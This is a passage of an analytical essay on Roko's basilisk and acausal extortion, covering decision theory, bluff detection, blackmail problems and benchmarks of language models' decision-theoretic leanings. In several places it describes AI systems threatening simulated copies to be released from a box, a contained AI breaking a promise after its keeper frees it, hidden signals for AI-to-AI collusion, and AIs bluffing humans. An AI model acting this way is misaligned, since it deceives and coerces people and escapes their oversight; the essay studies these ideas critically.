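The threatener gains only if the original person gives in. When Dup, Dr. Evil's duplicate, surrenders, the real battlestation stays armed, and when a simulated Dave opens the box, the AI stays inside. The original can't see how many copies exist, so his decision depends on how many he believes there are.

Suppose the person being threatened thinks there is a probability c that the threatener has made N copies of him. If learning that he is in this position doesn't change c, his chance of being a copy is c × N/(N + 1). With c at 1%, this is 0.5% for one copy and just under 1% for a million, so adding copies after the first can at most double the probability. Under the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to possibilities with more observers in his position, his chance of being a copy is cN/(1 + cN). This is also about 1% for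 one copy, but 99.99% for a million. His fear depends on how many copies he believes the threatener may have made, however, so the threatener can frighten him just as much without making any, unless he can tell whether the copies exist.

To avoid this problem, Elga stipulated that the Force never lies, and Armstrong asked readers to consider an AI they knew from its design to be trustworthy. Without such a guarantee, Dave should suspect a bluff, because once he has refused, torturing copies of him won't get the AI out of the box, and it could use the same computing power to prepare a better argument. It would also be odd for the AI to ask for his help if he were already a simulation inside it.

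An agent might also use simulations to predict what someone will do. Andrew Critch, quoted in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, thinks this would be inefficient. If two civilisations simulate each other, the simulations nest without end. Written arguments or formal proofs about each other's behaviour avoid this regress and take far less computation. Roko's AI would not need to predict what its donors would do, because they would already have done it.

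*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* identifies one way simulations could give an AI a real reason to punish. The AI might fear that it is itself a simulation, and that whoever is running it will punish it unless it punishes others. It would then punish to protect itself, a causal motive that requires neither an exotic decision theory nor any influence over the past.

This reason to punish could easily fail. The AI would have to think its simulator was more likely to want cruelty than to be testing it for kindness. Each simulation can also use only part of the computing power of the world above it, so there can't be many levels with millions of victims in each. Finally, the agent at the top must be one that nobody is simulating. If that agent sees no reason to be afraid, it never starts the chain, and no simulated AI faces the choice.

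People could try to exploit the same fear. A reply to the post describes Rolf Nelson's idea that humans could commit to creating thousands of AIs that would simulate the whole situation and punish any simulated AI that tortures people. A hostile AI could then never be sure it was in the real world, and might behave well to be safe. The post's author accepted that this might work as a deterrent, but objected that it would still mean creating intelligent observers to punish them if they misbehaved.

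## The conditions an acausal threat has to meet

Carrying out an acausal threat makes sense for the threatener only if five things are true together:

1. The target knows what the threatener wants and can supply it.
2. The target predicts the threatener well enough to tell a threat it would carry out from a bluff.
3. The threatener knows that the target's choice depends on that difference.
4. The threatener follows a decision theory that recommends carrying out threats after they have failed.
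5. The threatener gains more by carrying them out than it spends.

A threat can frighten someone without meeting most of these conditions. An AI might also punish people for other reasons, such as retribution, and then most of the conditions would be irrelevant.

### Knowing what the AI wants

Roko's original threat mostly meets the first condition, because a donor could understand the demand for all his disposable income and comply, though painfully.

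The version posted on LessWrong in April 2026 is vaguer. It drops CEV and imagines an AI that wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can, and that tortures people to the extent that they failed to make its existence more likely. The post's author had defended the assumption that the AI would want to exist in an earlier LessWrong thread. Nobody can predict a chess program's exact moves, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen, and the author thought people could similarly predict that a superintelligence will want to exist.

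That is plausible, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do. Money given to one laboratory might bring one AI closer and make another less likely, and nobody knows today which of them would make threats. Most people also have almost no influence over which AI gets built. The author admitted being unable to prevent the AI's creation, and a respondent answered that someone who can't affect whether it exists can't affect its incentives either. The author replied that an AI hoping to control a whole universe would care about tiny changes in its chances. If so, even a very small contribution could be worth extorting, and the argument against the threat has to depend mainly on the other conditions.

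### Telling a threat from a bluff

Yudkowsky described the main difficulty in a 2014 statement, which *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes at length. He didn't want to rely on the familiar objection that punishing past decisions achieves nothing, because most of the arguments for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma also count against that objection. His other objection applies even if the AI follows a decision theory like his own.

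In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does best if he defects after leading the other player to cooperate in the expectation that he will too. A sensible player therefore cooperates only if she knows enough about her partner to rule this out. In the basilisk's case, the donor cooperates by giving money. The AI's equivalent of cooperating is to punish him if he doesn't give, and its equivalent of defecting is to let him believe it would punish him and then not do it. If the AI can get the money either way, it will prefer to bluff, so the donor has to know it well enough to see that it isn't bluffing. Yudkowsky thought that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" had the knowledge to become a target in this way, even on purpose.

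He added that there were other obstacles, which he did not disclose in case this one had a flaw. Readers can't evaluate arguments they haven't seen, so these should reassure only people who already trust his judgement.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023) restates the argument in terms of brainpower. To make a specific, conditional deal with an AI, a person would have to simulate it in great detail, and Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying. Vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't count as simulating it. The size of the brain is a guess, but the point about imagination seems right, because a donor who pictures an AI that punishes people has only assumed that it would punish them, and he needed to find out whether it would.

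A respondent in the later thread made the same point using an AI that wants to make paperclips, a stock example of a superintelligence with a pointless goal. One such AI might have to carry out the torture to get its extra paperclips. Another might only let people believe it would torture them, and save the resources that torture would use. No human can model a superintelligence well enough to tell which one they are dealing with.

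### When following through pays

The argument is easier to assess as an inequality. Let p₁ be the chance that the target helps if the AI is one that would really punish him for refusing. Let p₀ be the chance that he helps if the AI would only bluff. If V is the value of his help to the AI and C is the expected cost of carrying out the punishment, then following through pays only if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C.

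Suppose that V is 10^12 and C is 1, which isn't absurd for an AI that wants a universe and has to use a little computing power. Punishment is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of help by more than one in a trillion. A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* made a similar point by asking why the AI would need a target with such detailed knowledge, since torture might be worthwhile if it made cooperation even slightly more likely.

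It might, but p₁ − p₀ compares two kinds of AI, whereas the commenter seems to compare a world with the threat and a world without it. Suppose a donor has a 1% chance of giving if he has never heard of the basilisk and a 90% chance once it has terrified him. Fear has raised the chance by 89 percentage points. But if he can't tell a punisher from a bluffer, he is 90% likely to give whichever one he faces, so p₁ − p₀ is zero and the AI loses 1 by following through.

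It helps to split the rise into two parts. Suppose the donor thinks about the AI and decides either that it would punish him or that it is bluffing. Let h be the chance that he expects punishment when the AI would really punish, and f the chance that he expects it when the AI is bluffing. He gives with probability b if he expects punishment and with probability a if he doesn't. Then

p₁ − p₀ = (h − f) × (b − a).

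The first bracket is how well his expectation tracks the truth, and the second is how much that expectation changes what he does. If either is zero, the AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat.

| Target | h − f | b − a | Rise in the chance of help | AI's net gain from following through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrified, but can't detect a bluff | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | −1 |
| Detects every bluff, but never gives in | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
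| Slightly worried, and barely better than guessing | 10^-6 | 0.01 | 10^-8 | 9,999 |
| Reads the AI's code perfectly, and usually gives in | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | About 890 billion |

The argument is hard to dismiss completely because, with stakes as lopsided as those in the third row, almost any ability to detect a bluff would be enough.

The table also shows why people's distress about the basilisk is weak evidence that an AI would benefit from being one. The distress suggests that b is greater than a, but doesn't show that people would feel any calmer if the AI were bluffing. One of the April 2026 post's main reasons for thinking such a benefit likely is that the basilisk still deeply disturbs many people, despite all the arguments against it. Roko's evidence, the person at SIAI who had nightmares, had the same weakness.

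Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, has described a similar mistake about a promise. A keeper has locked up an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it offers her half the universe if she lets it out. She partly understands its code and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word. That gives her a quarter of the universe on average, which is better than she expects from the next AI, so she releases it. Her estimate may be sensible, but it doesn't depend on what the AI will actually do. A treacherous AI would have looked the same to her, and she would have released that too. The AI therefore loses nothing by breaking its promise, and gets twice as many paperclips as it would by keeping it.

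### Whether crude prediction is enough

The best reply is that the donor's prediction doesn't have to be good. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor with accuracy p has an h − f of 2p − 1. Taking one box breaks even at an accuracy of 50.05%, where h − f is only 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 that the one-boxer gives up. In the basilisk's case, the donor is the predictor and the AI is the player. If the AI stands to gain a trillion times what it spends, the donor can be a far worse predictor than the one in Newcomb's problem.

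The April 2026 post also argues that people can predict the relevant part of the AI. Nearly all of a superintelligence's mind, however large, has no bearing on whether it punishes a donor. That decision might depend on a short argument about whether punishing people makes such AIs more common, which humans can follow because they thought of it. If the same argument determines both what the AI does and what the donor expects, the two are connected like the calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The donor would then need far less knowledge of the AI than Yudkowsky requires.

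As the author says, a prediction doesn't have to cover the whole mind. Someone can know that a calculator will show 7336 without knowing anything about its circuits. But the donor's short argument ends with the AI punishing him, and a bluffing AI can follow the same argument and then consider whether anything depends on its actually punishing him. The donor expects punishment both from an AI that would carry it out and from one that is bluffing. His expectation is therefore more like a card with 7336 written on it than a second calculator, because it would be the same whatever the AI did.

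The post considers a version of this objection, in which the AI runs the human's reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the result. Its author replies that, under a logical decision theory, if the AI could ignore the result, the human was wrong to find the reasoning sound. That seems true, but it doesn't strengthen the threat, because the donor then has to know whether the reasoning is sound for a superintelligence that has thought about it much longer than he has. Yudkowsky said nobody had this knowledge.

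Soares uses another variant of Newcomb's problem to show that logical decision theories don't always favour taking one box. In this variant, a character called Omicron has already decided whether to fill the opaque box, but nothing suggests that she based her decision on a forecast of the player's choice. A player who follows a logical theory then takes both boxes, because the player's choice doesn't affect what is in them. Someone who expects every AI of a certain kind to punish him is in Omicron's position. The AI can accept his help and skip the punishment, which is equivalent to taking both boxes.

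A defender could still say that if it were rational for an AI to follow through, careful people might be very slightly more likely to expect it. The table suggests that this very slight tendency would be enough, and the possibility is hard to rule out. But following through is rational only if people can detect bluffs, and careful people will notice that they can't. To the extent that their reasoning is accurate, they should expect a bluff.

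The trillion-to-one ratio also favors the threat, because it assumes that punishing people would take the AI only a little electricity. The April 2026 post mentions that friendlier superintelligences elsewhere might attack an AI that tortured people. If this reduced the space the AI could control by one millionth on average, then punishing would have to raise its chance of existing by at least one part in a million. In the units used above, C would be 10^6 instead of 1. The post's author thinks one millionth is probably a vast overestimate, and it may be, but the example shows how quickly the required rise grows if the AI would lose more than a little electricity.

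### What the AI knows about the donor

Even a donor who could detect bluffs would be in no danger unless the AI knew he could. One respondent in the thread thought the AI could know nothing about him, because "acausal" means that no information passes in either direction. The April 2026 post's author replied that the AI would come into existence on the same planet as the people it threatened. This is a good answer, because plenty of information can travel forward from the donor to the AI, even though none can travel back.

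In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can study the player. Here the donor has to predict the AI's choice with nothing to study, while the AI can study him as much as it likes. Its knowledge also weakens the threat, because the more it learns about how he reached his decision, the more certain it can be that he would have decided the same way if it had been bluffing.

This may explain a remark that a respondent in the thread attributed to Soares. In an earlier discussion, someone had said that an AI might follow through even if there was only a small chance that it was worthwhile, and asked whether a superintelligence could really get that chance below about one in 10^24. Soares reportedly answered, "Flatly: yes."

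This would be far too confident as a statement about what a human should believe, because nobody today should be that certain of anything about how a superintelligence would behave. It makes more sense as a claim about the AI's own estimate of p₁ − p₀, since the AI could have evidence that settles a question on which people are reasonably unsure.

Soares's reported answer still has no derivation, and a cautious AI might leave more room for error than one part in 10^24. But its errors wouldn't necessarily favour punishment. If the AI has misunderstood the donor, a policy of actually punishing people might have made him less likely to help, perhaps because he detests the sort of AI that would do it. An AI that doesn't know whether the policy very slightly raised or very slightly lowered the chance of his help has no reason to spend resources on punishment.

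### Punishing people in only a few worlds

The April 2026 post has another answer to the objection about wasted resources. The AI could punish people only in worlds with some rare, randomly distributed property. If a fraction q of worlds have that property, the average amount of resources it uses per donor falls from C to q × C. With q at one in a million and C at 1, that average is 10^-6.

The donor would also have much less to fear. If his willingness to give falls in proportion to the chance of punishment, the condition becomes

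q × (p₁ − p₀) × V > q × C,

and q cancels out. The AI could try to make up for this by making each punishment a million times as severe, but then most of the cost would return. It would save only on fixed costs, such as finding or reconstructing the donor in the first place.

The scheme would let the AI use far fewer resources without weakening the threat if a one-in-a-million chance of torture frightened the donor as much as certain torture. Some people may react this way. But someone who doesn't react to a fall from certainty to one in a million is unlikely to react to a further fall to zero, so the AI could skip the punishment altogether and save the remaining resources. Reducing the resources that punishment takes doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because if p₁ − p₀ is zero, using any resources on punishment is a waste.

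The post ends by observing that LessWrong's users agree that the basilisk doesn't work on humans but don't agree on why. It concludes that the question is still open, and that a rational person who has already thought deeply about the threat would give in to it. But most of the objections concern different conditions, all of which must hold for the threat to work. Disagreement about which condition fails is therefore no reason to think that the threat would succeed.

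### Which decision theories AI models favour

The AI has to reason acausally, but the donor doesn't have to if he lives until it arrives. His refusal today would then cause his punishment later, so even under CDT he should give if he is sure enough that the punishment will come.

Under CDT, the AI should not punish him. On the usual reading, the same is true under EDT, because once the AI has seen that he refused, punishing him would not be evidence that he gave after all. The AI has to be updateless to carry out the threat.

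A superintelligence might not become updateless unless someone designed it that way. One participant in the thread pointed out that an AI following CDT has a reason to rewrite itself to keep acausal bargains, but only those that start after the rewrite, which is too late for the donor. The April 2026 poster replied that an AI might already have adopted timeless decision theory by the time it became superintelligent, and would then have no reason to give it up. Whether an AI adopts that theory depends on its training, so present-day models offer some indirect evidence.

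A team at Redwood Research created the most systematic test, DTBench. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case, and 130 about a model's own attitudes, such as whether to take one box. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. Anthropic uses the first set for a fifth of its index of conceptual reasoning but leaves out the attitude questions, so a model can't raise its score just by favouring one theory.

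Models that do better on the first set tend to favour EDT over CDT on the second. The benchmark's researchers found a correlation of about 0.8 across all the models they tested, with 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's. They don't know why the two are correlated. Better models might be better at applying a bias that all models share, but general ability still predicted a model's attitudes towards a scenario after the researchers controlled for how well the model understood it. Commenters suspected that the models had learned the preference for EDT from LessWrong, or from text that LessWrong had influenced, which would make it weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would conclude for itself.

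The preference can also depend on how someone asks. In another test, one of Anthropic's Fable models took two boxes by default but one box when prompted to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Some of the attitude questions also don't measure attitudes well. In one from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, though someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same.

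An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, found that seven leading models all chose one box. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to a separate probability puzzle.) A second version of the test reduced the million-dollar prize to $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, one box is then worth about $991 on average and two boxes about $1,010, so even EDT recommends taking both. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok did the same calculation but still chose one, which looks more like repeating a famous answer than following a decision theory. The models that answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke, as FDT recommends.

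None of this shows that a model would carry out a failed threat. DTBench mostly doesn't distinguish EDT from the updateless theories, although the DTBench paper reports that models typically express a preference for FDT or UDT when asked directly. A model may also not act on the theory it prefers, and one that takes one box to get a million dollars may still have values that rule out torture.

More capable models seem to be moving away from CDT, which weakens the simplest objection to the basilisk, that any sensible AI would follow CDT and see no point in punishing people for what they did in the past. Developers have started to treat this as a safety question, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a decision theory evaluation in its alignment assessment. If the trend continues, the fourth condition may be one of the easier ones for a future AI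 to meet, and the case against the basilisk will depend even more on the donor's inability to detect a bluff.

### Threats between advanced AIs

Yudkowsky's objection is about what humans can know. He allowed that two AIs that knew enough about each other and strongly wanted to cooperate might overcome the same obstacle in a prisoner's dilemma. A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed with him that acausal extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs, but was "pretty worried" about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human values. Two AIs on the same planet could send each other threats directly. Acausal threats would matter between AIs too far apart to communicate, or between an AI and a successor that nobody has built yet.

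Such AIs might predict each other with proofs instead of simulations, as Critch suggested. In *Acausal normalcy*, he points to a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that two AIs both keep a certain bargain. Suppose each AI's design makes it keep the bargain if it can prove that "if x is provable, then x is true". The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, then x is true" is also true, trivially.
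2. So if x is provable, that conditional statement is provable too.
3. By the AIs' design, if the conditional statement is provable, both keep the bargain and x is true.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if x is provable, then x is true.
5. Step 4 is a proof of the conditional statement, so the statement is provable.
6. By the AIs' design, both keep the bargain.

This requires each AI to know how the other works, and both to be built to respond to this kind of proof. Two AIs that would benefit from a bargain have a reason to be built that way, but a potential victim of extortion doesn't, and might do better with a policy of refusing all threats.

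Today's models can't yet read each other like this. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma, telling each how similar it was to the other player. When told nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the stated similarity rose from 0% to 100%, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, and most of their written reasoning appealed to their own interests. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of its answers when the stated similarity was 80%, then fell to zero. These percentages are rough because each setting had only ten answers.

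The study also suggests how agents could handle partial similarity. Let b be the probability that the other player will change its move if you change yours. Standard game theory corresponds to a b of zero, and exact copies to a b of one. In the earlier dilemma, with its prizes of $15, $10 and $1, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting can expect 15 − 14b dollars instead of $10. Switching stops paying once b reaches about 36%, so AIs could cooperate without being close to perfect copies. But the study works this out only for games in which both sides have the same options and payoffs, and a threatener and its victim do not.

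More worryingly, some of the models cooperated because of worthless information. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. They reacted to what they were told about the other player, much as a frightened donor reacts to a story about an AI. Another agent could exploit this by faking similarity and then defecting. For now, this gives other agents a reason to bluff, but that could change as models get better at checking what is true.

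An AI could make itself readable to other AIs without becoming readable to humans. Soares imagines one whose mind includes a hidden password that a superintelligence could find and a human could not. The AI cooperates with anyone who knows the password and cheats everyone else. Similarly, an AI could carry out its threats against rivals that would detect a bluff, and only bluff with humans who would not.

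Critch hopes that advanced agents would develop shared norms about how to treat each other, and some people take this as a reason to expect a norm against extortion. According to the April 2026 post, that norm probably wouldn't cover us. People leave animals out of their moral bargaining because animals can't take part in the discussion, and superintelligences might exclude humans for a similar reason.

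People could also suffer from such threats without being the targets. An AI that cares about people can be threatened with harm to them, whereas one that wants only paperclips can be threatened only with losing paperclips. If a hostile AI could predict the caring AI well enough, and the caring AI could tell that the hostile one wasn't bluffing, humans might become hostages in a dispute they had no part in and could not follow. The commenter who raised this worry thought that fully understanding the problem would require philosophical advances that people are unlikely to make soon without a superintelligence's help.

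## Refusing threats as a policy

If the target of an acausal threat would refuse whatever the threatener did, a threatener that knew this could gain nothing by threatening him, and would waste any resources it used to punish him. This reasoning underlies the equilibrium in Yudkowsky's 2010 comment, where everyone ignores attempts at blackmail and so nobody makes any. If it works, it is a more general answer than people's inability to detect a bluff, because it would also protect advanced AIs that can detect bluffs.

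The reasoning assumes that the threatener can tell people who refuse from people who give in. It also assumes that the threatener only wants what it can get from them, and would leave them alone if it expected to get nothing.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it online unless he sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would do each of them $1,000,000 of damage, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She can predict perfectly what he will do, and she runs the program only if she predicts that he will pay. He then learns from a letter that the program is running.

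A fallible blackmailer would have to be very sure that her target would pay. If she thinks he will pay with probability q, running the program is worth $1,000 × q − $1,000,000 × (1 − q) to her, which is positive only if q is above about 99.9%. Baumann's Alice, whose button cost her $500, could profit from threatening someone only slightly more than one-third likely to pay. The less a threat costs to carry out, the more reliably people have to refuse to make it unprofitable.

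Before any letter arrives, a follower of CDT or EDT would pay for a binding contract to refuse. Once he has the letter, he would rather pay the blackmailer. Under CDT, he pays because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Under EDT, he pays for the same reason, because he already knows that the program is running and refusing is no longer evidence that it isn't. The blackmailer predicts this, so she sends letters to followers of both theories.

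A follower of FDT asks what would happen if his decision procedure answered "refuse" on reading such a letter. The blackmailer would have predicted this and never run the program, so the follower would have lost nothing. If the procedure answered "pay", he would have lost $1,000. He therefore refuses, even while holding the letter, and a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends him one.

He would also refuse if the blackmailer made occasional mistakes. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing then loses an average of $900, which is still less than $1,000. The two policies break even at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that FDT recommends paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of a rate at which FDT pays, but refusing would then lose only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.)

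FDT therefore recommends refusing a threat only when the chance of being threatened anyway, multiplied by the threatened harm, is smaller than the loss from giving in. If the harm is a billion times as bad as giving in, that chance has to be below one in a billion. In some versions of the basilisk, the torture is so extreme that the chance would have to be about this low, though a superintelligence with good records would also misjudge people far less often than a human blackmailer would.

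### Retro Blackmail

In mechanical blackmail, a follower of CDT could protect himself by signing a contract early enough. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, he would turn the contract down. A wealthy AI trades on the stock market. A researcher has a copy of its original source code and can use it to predict what the AI will do. He also has a virus that would cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI paid him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After he gets the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher allows for this in his prediction.

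Under CDT, the AI declines to rewrite itself, because the researcher is studying an old copy and nothing the AI does now can physically change what that copy does. If the copy would have rewritten itself, the researcher will leave the AI alone anyway. If it wouldn't have, he will release the virus, and an AI that had bound itself to refuse would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that an AI certain of the virus's release might even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten. The researcher finds the same reasoning in the copy, releases the virus and gets his money.

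EDT does better at this stage. The AI hasn't seen the virus yet, so deciding to rewrite itself is strong evidence that the researcher will find a copy that refuses to pay, much as taking one box in Newcomb's problem is evidence that the box contains the million. An AI following EDT would therefore accept the change, and the researcher would never threaten it. If it had no chance to rewrite itself and the virus arrived, it would pay.

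An agent following FDT or UDT refuses without having to be rewritten, because it treats its own decision and the copy's as one decision. Choosing whole policies in advance isn't enough to make an agent refuse, since an updateless version of CDT would still regard the copy as a separate party and give in.

EDT has its own weakness, which Soares and Fallenstein show with a different demand. The trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether the scandal is real sends a message in exactly two situations: if there is no scandal and he predicts that the AI will pay him $100 million on reading the message, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. The message explains all this and asks for the money. Under EDT the AI pays, because paying would mean that there was no scandal. The researcher can't cause or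 prevent the scandal, so this isn't really a threat, but an AI that pays loses an average of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that refuses.

| Theory | Message about the scandal | Mechanical blackmail | Retro Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | refuses | pays | declines to rewrite itself, then pays |
| Updateless CDT | refuses | refuses | pays |
| EDT | pays | pays | rewrites itself if it can, otherwise pays |
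| FDT | refuses | refuses | refuses |

Retro Blackmail has some bearing on the basilisk, because a future AI would also work from old records. Someone who resolves in 2026 to refuse threats can't change what he wrote in 2020. But the AI would also have a record of whether he gave in, which the researcher in Retro Blackmail has to guess.

### Refusing after the threat has arrived

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that rejected it, calls FDT's advice about blackmail insane in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would keep it secret. She is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks you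 should obviously pay. FDT says you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed and can't choose otherwise.

The LessWrong user Heighn replied in *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* that followers of FDT practically never end up in this position, because the blackmailer knows that they wouldn't pay. In a later exchange with the user omnizoid, *The omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, he added that you first make the decision in the blackmailer's head, when she predicts what you will do. Suppose she blackmails one refuser in a googol (10^100) by mistake, and ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. People who pay then nearly always lose a dollar, while people who refuse lose an average of $10^-94.

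Omnizoid answered in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that nobody disputes this. It may well be better to be the kind of agent who refuses, but a theory of rational choice should tell you what to do in the situation you are actually in. Schwarz makes a similar point about the claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals. Followers of CDT do far better among people who have been blackmailed, though followers of FDT may do better if you also count how often people are blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

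Gauthier and Lewis had the same disagreement about nuclear retaliation, but here the question is whether to resist a threat when it would have been better not to face one. Anyone who agrees with Lewis and Parfit that the benefits of having a disposition don't make it rational to act on it should probably side with Schwarz about the letter.

However, Schwarz's argument depends on the threat already being in place, so that refusing can only make things worse. In the basilisk's case, the AI doesn't exist yet, and a donor has no evidence that it will adopt a policy of punishing people. How people respond would help determine whether the policy was worth adopting. A donor can therefore agree with Schwarz about how to respond to a blackmailer's letter and still see a point in refusing the AI.

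### Telling a threat from an offer

A policy of refusing threats also needs a way to recognise them, since an agent that refused everything resembling pressure would miss out on good trades. The obvious method is to compare the possible outcomes of a proposal with a default, such as what would have happened if the proposer had never approached you. If someone proposes to sell you food, you end up at least as well off as in the default whether or not you buy it. If someone proposes not to blow up your car in exchange for $500, you end up worse off than in the default whether you pay or refuse.

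Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, wasn't satisfied with this appeal to a default. He asked why the default should matter once the proposal has been made, since it is no longer available by then. Without some reason to prefer one default to another, not blowing up a car looks like an act of charity. He suspected that we call something "blackmail" when part of the mind recommends not cooperating, for reasons we aren't conscious of. If so, people who follow the rule "don't give in to blackmail" must rely mostly on intuition to recognize blackmail.

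Robert Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem in print, had addressed the same question in his work on coercion. He proposed that a threat makes the consequences of an action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer makes them better. But "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggested that where the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient would prefer, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

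A moral baseline is appropriate for deciding whether somebody has been wronged. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017), for example, argues that blackmail is wrong because the proposal is coercive and the resulting agreement is fraudulent. A moral baseline is less useful for deciding whether to refuse a threat, because the point of refusing is to remove the other party's incentive to make it. That decision should depend on what they would have done if they had thought you couldn't respond to incentives at all.

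Suppose a man will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if you pay him $1,000. If he would have saved the child had he thought you couldn't pay, he is holding back to get your money, and he would have saved the child for nothing had he known that your policy was to refuse. If he would otherwise have walked past, your $1,000 buys a rescue that wouldn't have happened without it. He may behave the same way in both cases when he makes the proposal.

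Another distinguishing feature of threats is that carrying them out usually hurts the threatener. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture first given in 1959, Daniel Ellsberg said that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out is harmful to the threatener or irrational, so the threatener has to find ways to make them believable. Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (March 2010) gives a simple numerical example in which a baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for the baron, and the second is how good it is for the countess.

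| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron keeps quiet | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Revealing the affair makes the baron 100 worse off than keeping quiet, whatever the countess does. He would never reveal it for its own sake, so he has a reason to threaten to reveal it only if she might pay.

Some agents do harm for their own reasons and offer to stop. A bank that repossesses a house wants the house or the money from selling it, and would repossess it even if the owner could not respond to warnings, so refusing to pay gives the bank no reason to leave the owner alone. A commenter under Samin's *How to Give in to Threats without Incentivizing Them* notes that anyone who treats "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" as a threat to be ignored will fare badly.

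An AI with retributive values would be more like the bank than the baron. It would punish people no matter how many of them had refused, so its willingness to spare those who had helped would be an offer. A policy of refusing threats protects only against the kind of AI that Roko described, not against a retributive one.

A threatener could try to exploit this distinction by changing itself. If the baron took a pill that made him enjoy scandal, he would want to reveal the affair anyway, and his proposal to keep quiet for money would become an offer. Samin answers that the countess should still treat the proposal as a threat if the baron took the pill because he expected people to give in to agents like that. This seems right as a matter of incentives, but it requires the countess to know why he took the pill. One commenter pointed out that everybody swerves to avoid a boulder rolling towards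 their car, so threateners have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin would swerve for natural boulders but not for ones that somebody had rolled to influence him, though a driver doesn't always have time to find out which kind it is.

### Commitment races

Armstrong's baron can choose between four tactics. If the countess treats his tactic as fixed and responds as well as she can, he gets 0 by keeping quiet whatever she does, −100 by revealing the affair whatever she does, 0 by revealing it only if she pays, and 10 by revealing it only if she refuses. He therefore chooses the last tactic, and she pays.

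The countess could do the same to the baron. If he treated her refusal as fixed, his best response would be to keep quiet, and both would get 0. Armstrong, reporting a model of Yudkowsky's, says that the baron has a "superior epistemic vantage", meaning that he can take into account how she will respond to his tactic, while she has to accept the tactic as given. They can't both have this advantage. If each commits without regard to the other, the baron reveals the affair and both get −100.

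One of the first commenters concluded that "who precommits first wins". If this is true, each side has a reason to commit as early as possible, before it learns what the other has done and perhaps before it has thought very hard. Daniel Kokotajlo calls this the problem of commitment races. An agent that waits to gather more information, which is normally sensible, may learn that its opponent has already committed and that it would do better to give in. But if both agents commit in ignorance, they may end up carrying out threats that neither would have made after a little more thought.

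Another commenter replied that no agent commits "first", because an agent's source code already determines what it will do. If the countess follows an updateless theory, she acts as she would have committed to acting, so she can't be too late to commit. It doesn't matter when she hears about the baron's commitment if she doesn't intend to take it into account. Samin similarly argues that an agent can ignore information when using it would encourage threats.

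This deals with the timing but doesn't settle who wins, because the baron can be updateless too. A commenter on Samin's post explained the difficulty and referred readers to the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose research is partly about this problem. Each side wants to adopt a strategy that doesn't depend on the other's, so that the other side adapts, either by leaving the target alone or by giving in to the threat. Their problems look symmetrical. Targets may have some advantage, such as their ability to cooperate with each other, but threateners may have advantages too, and the commenter was not persuaded that the targets' advantages were strong enough to rely on.

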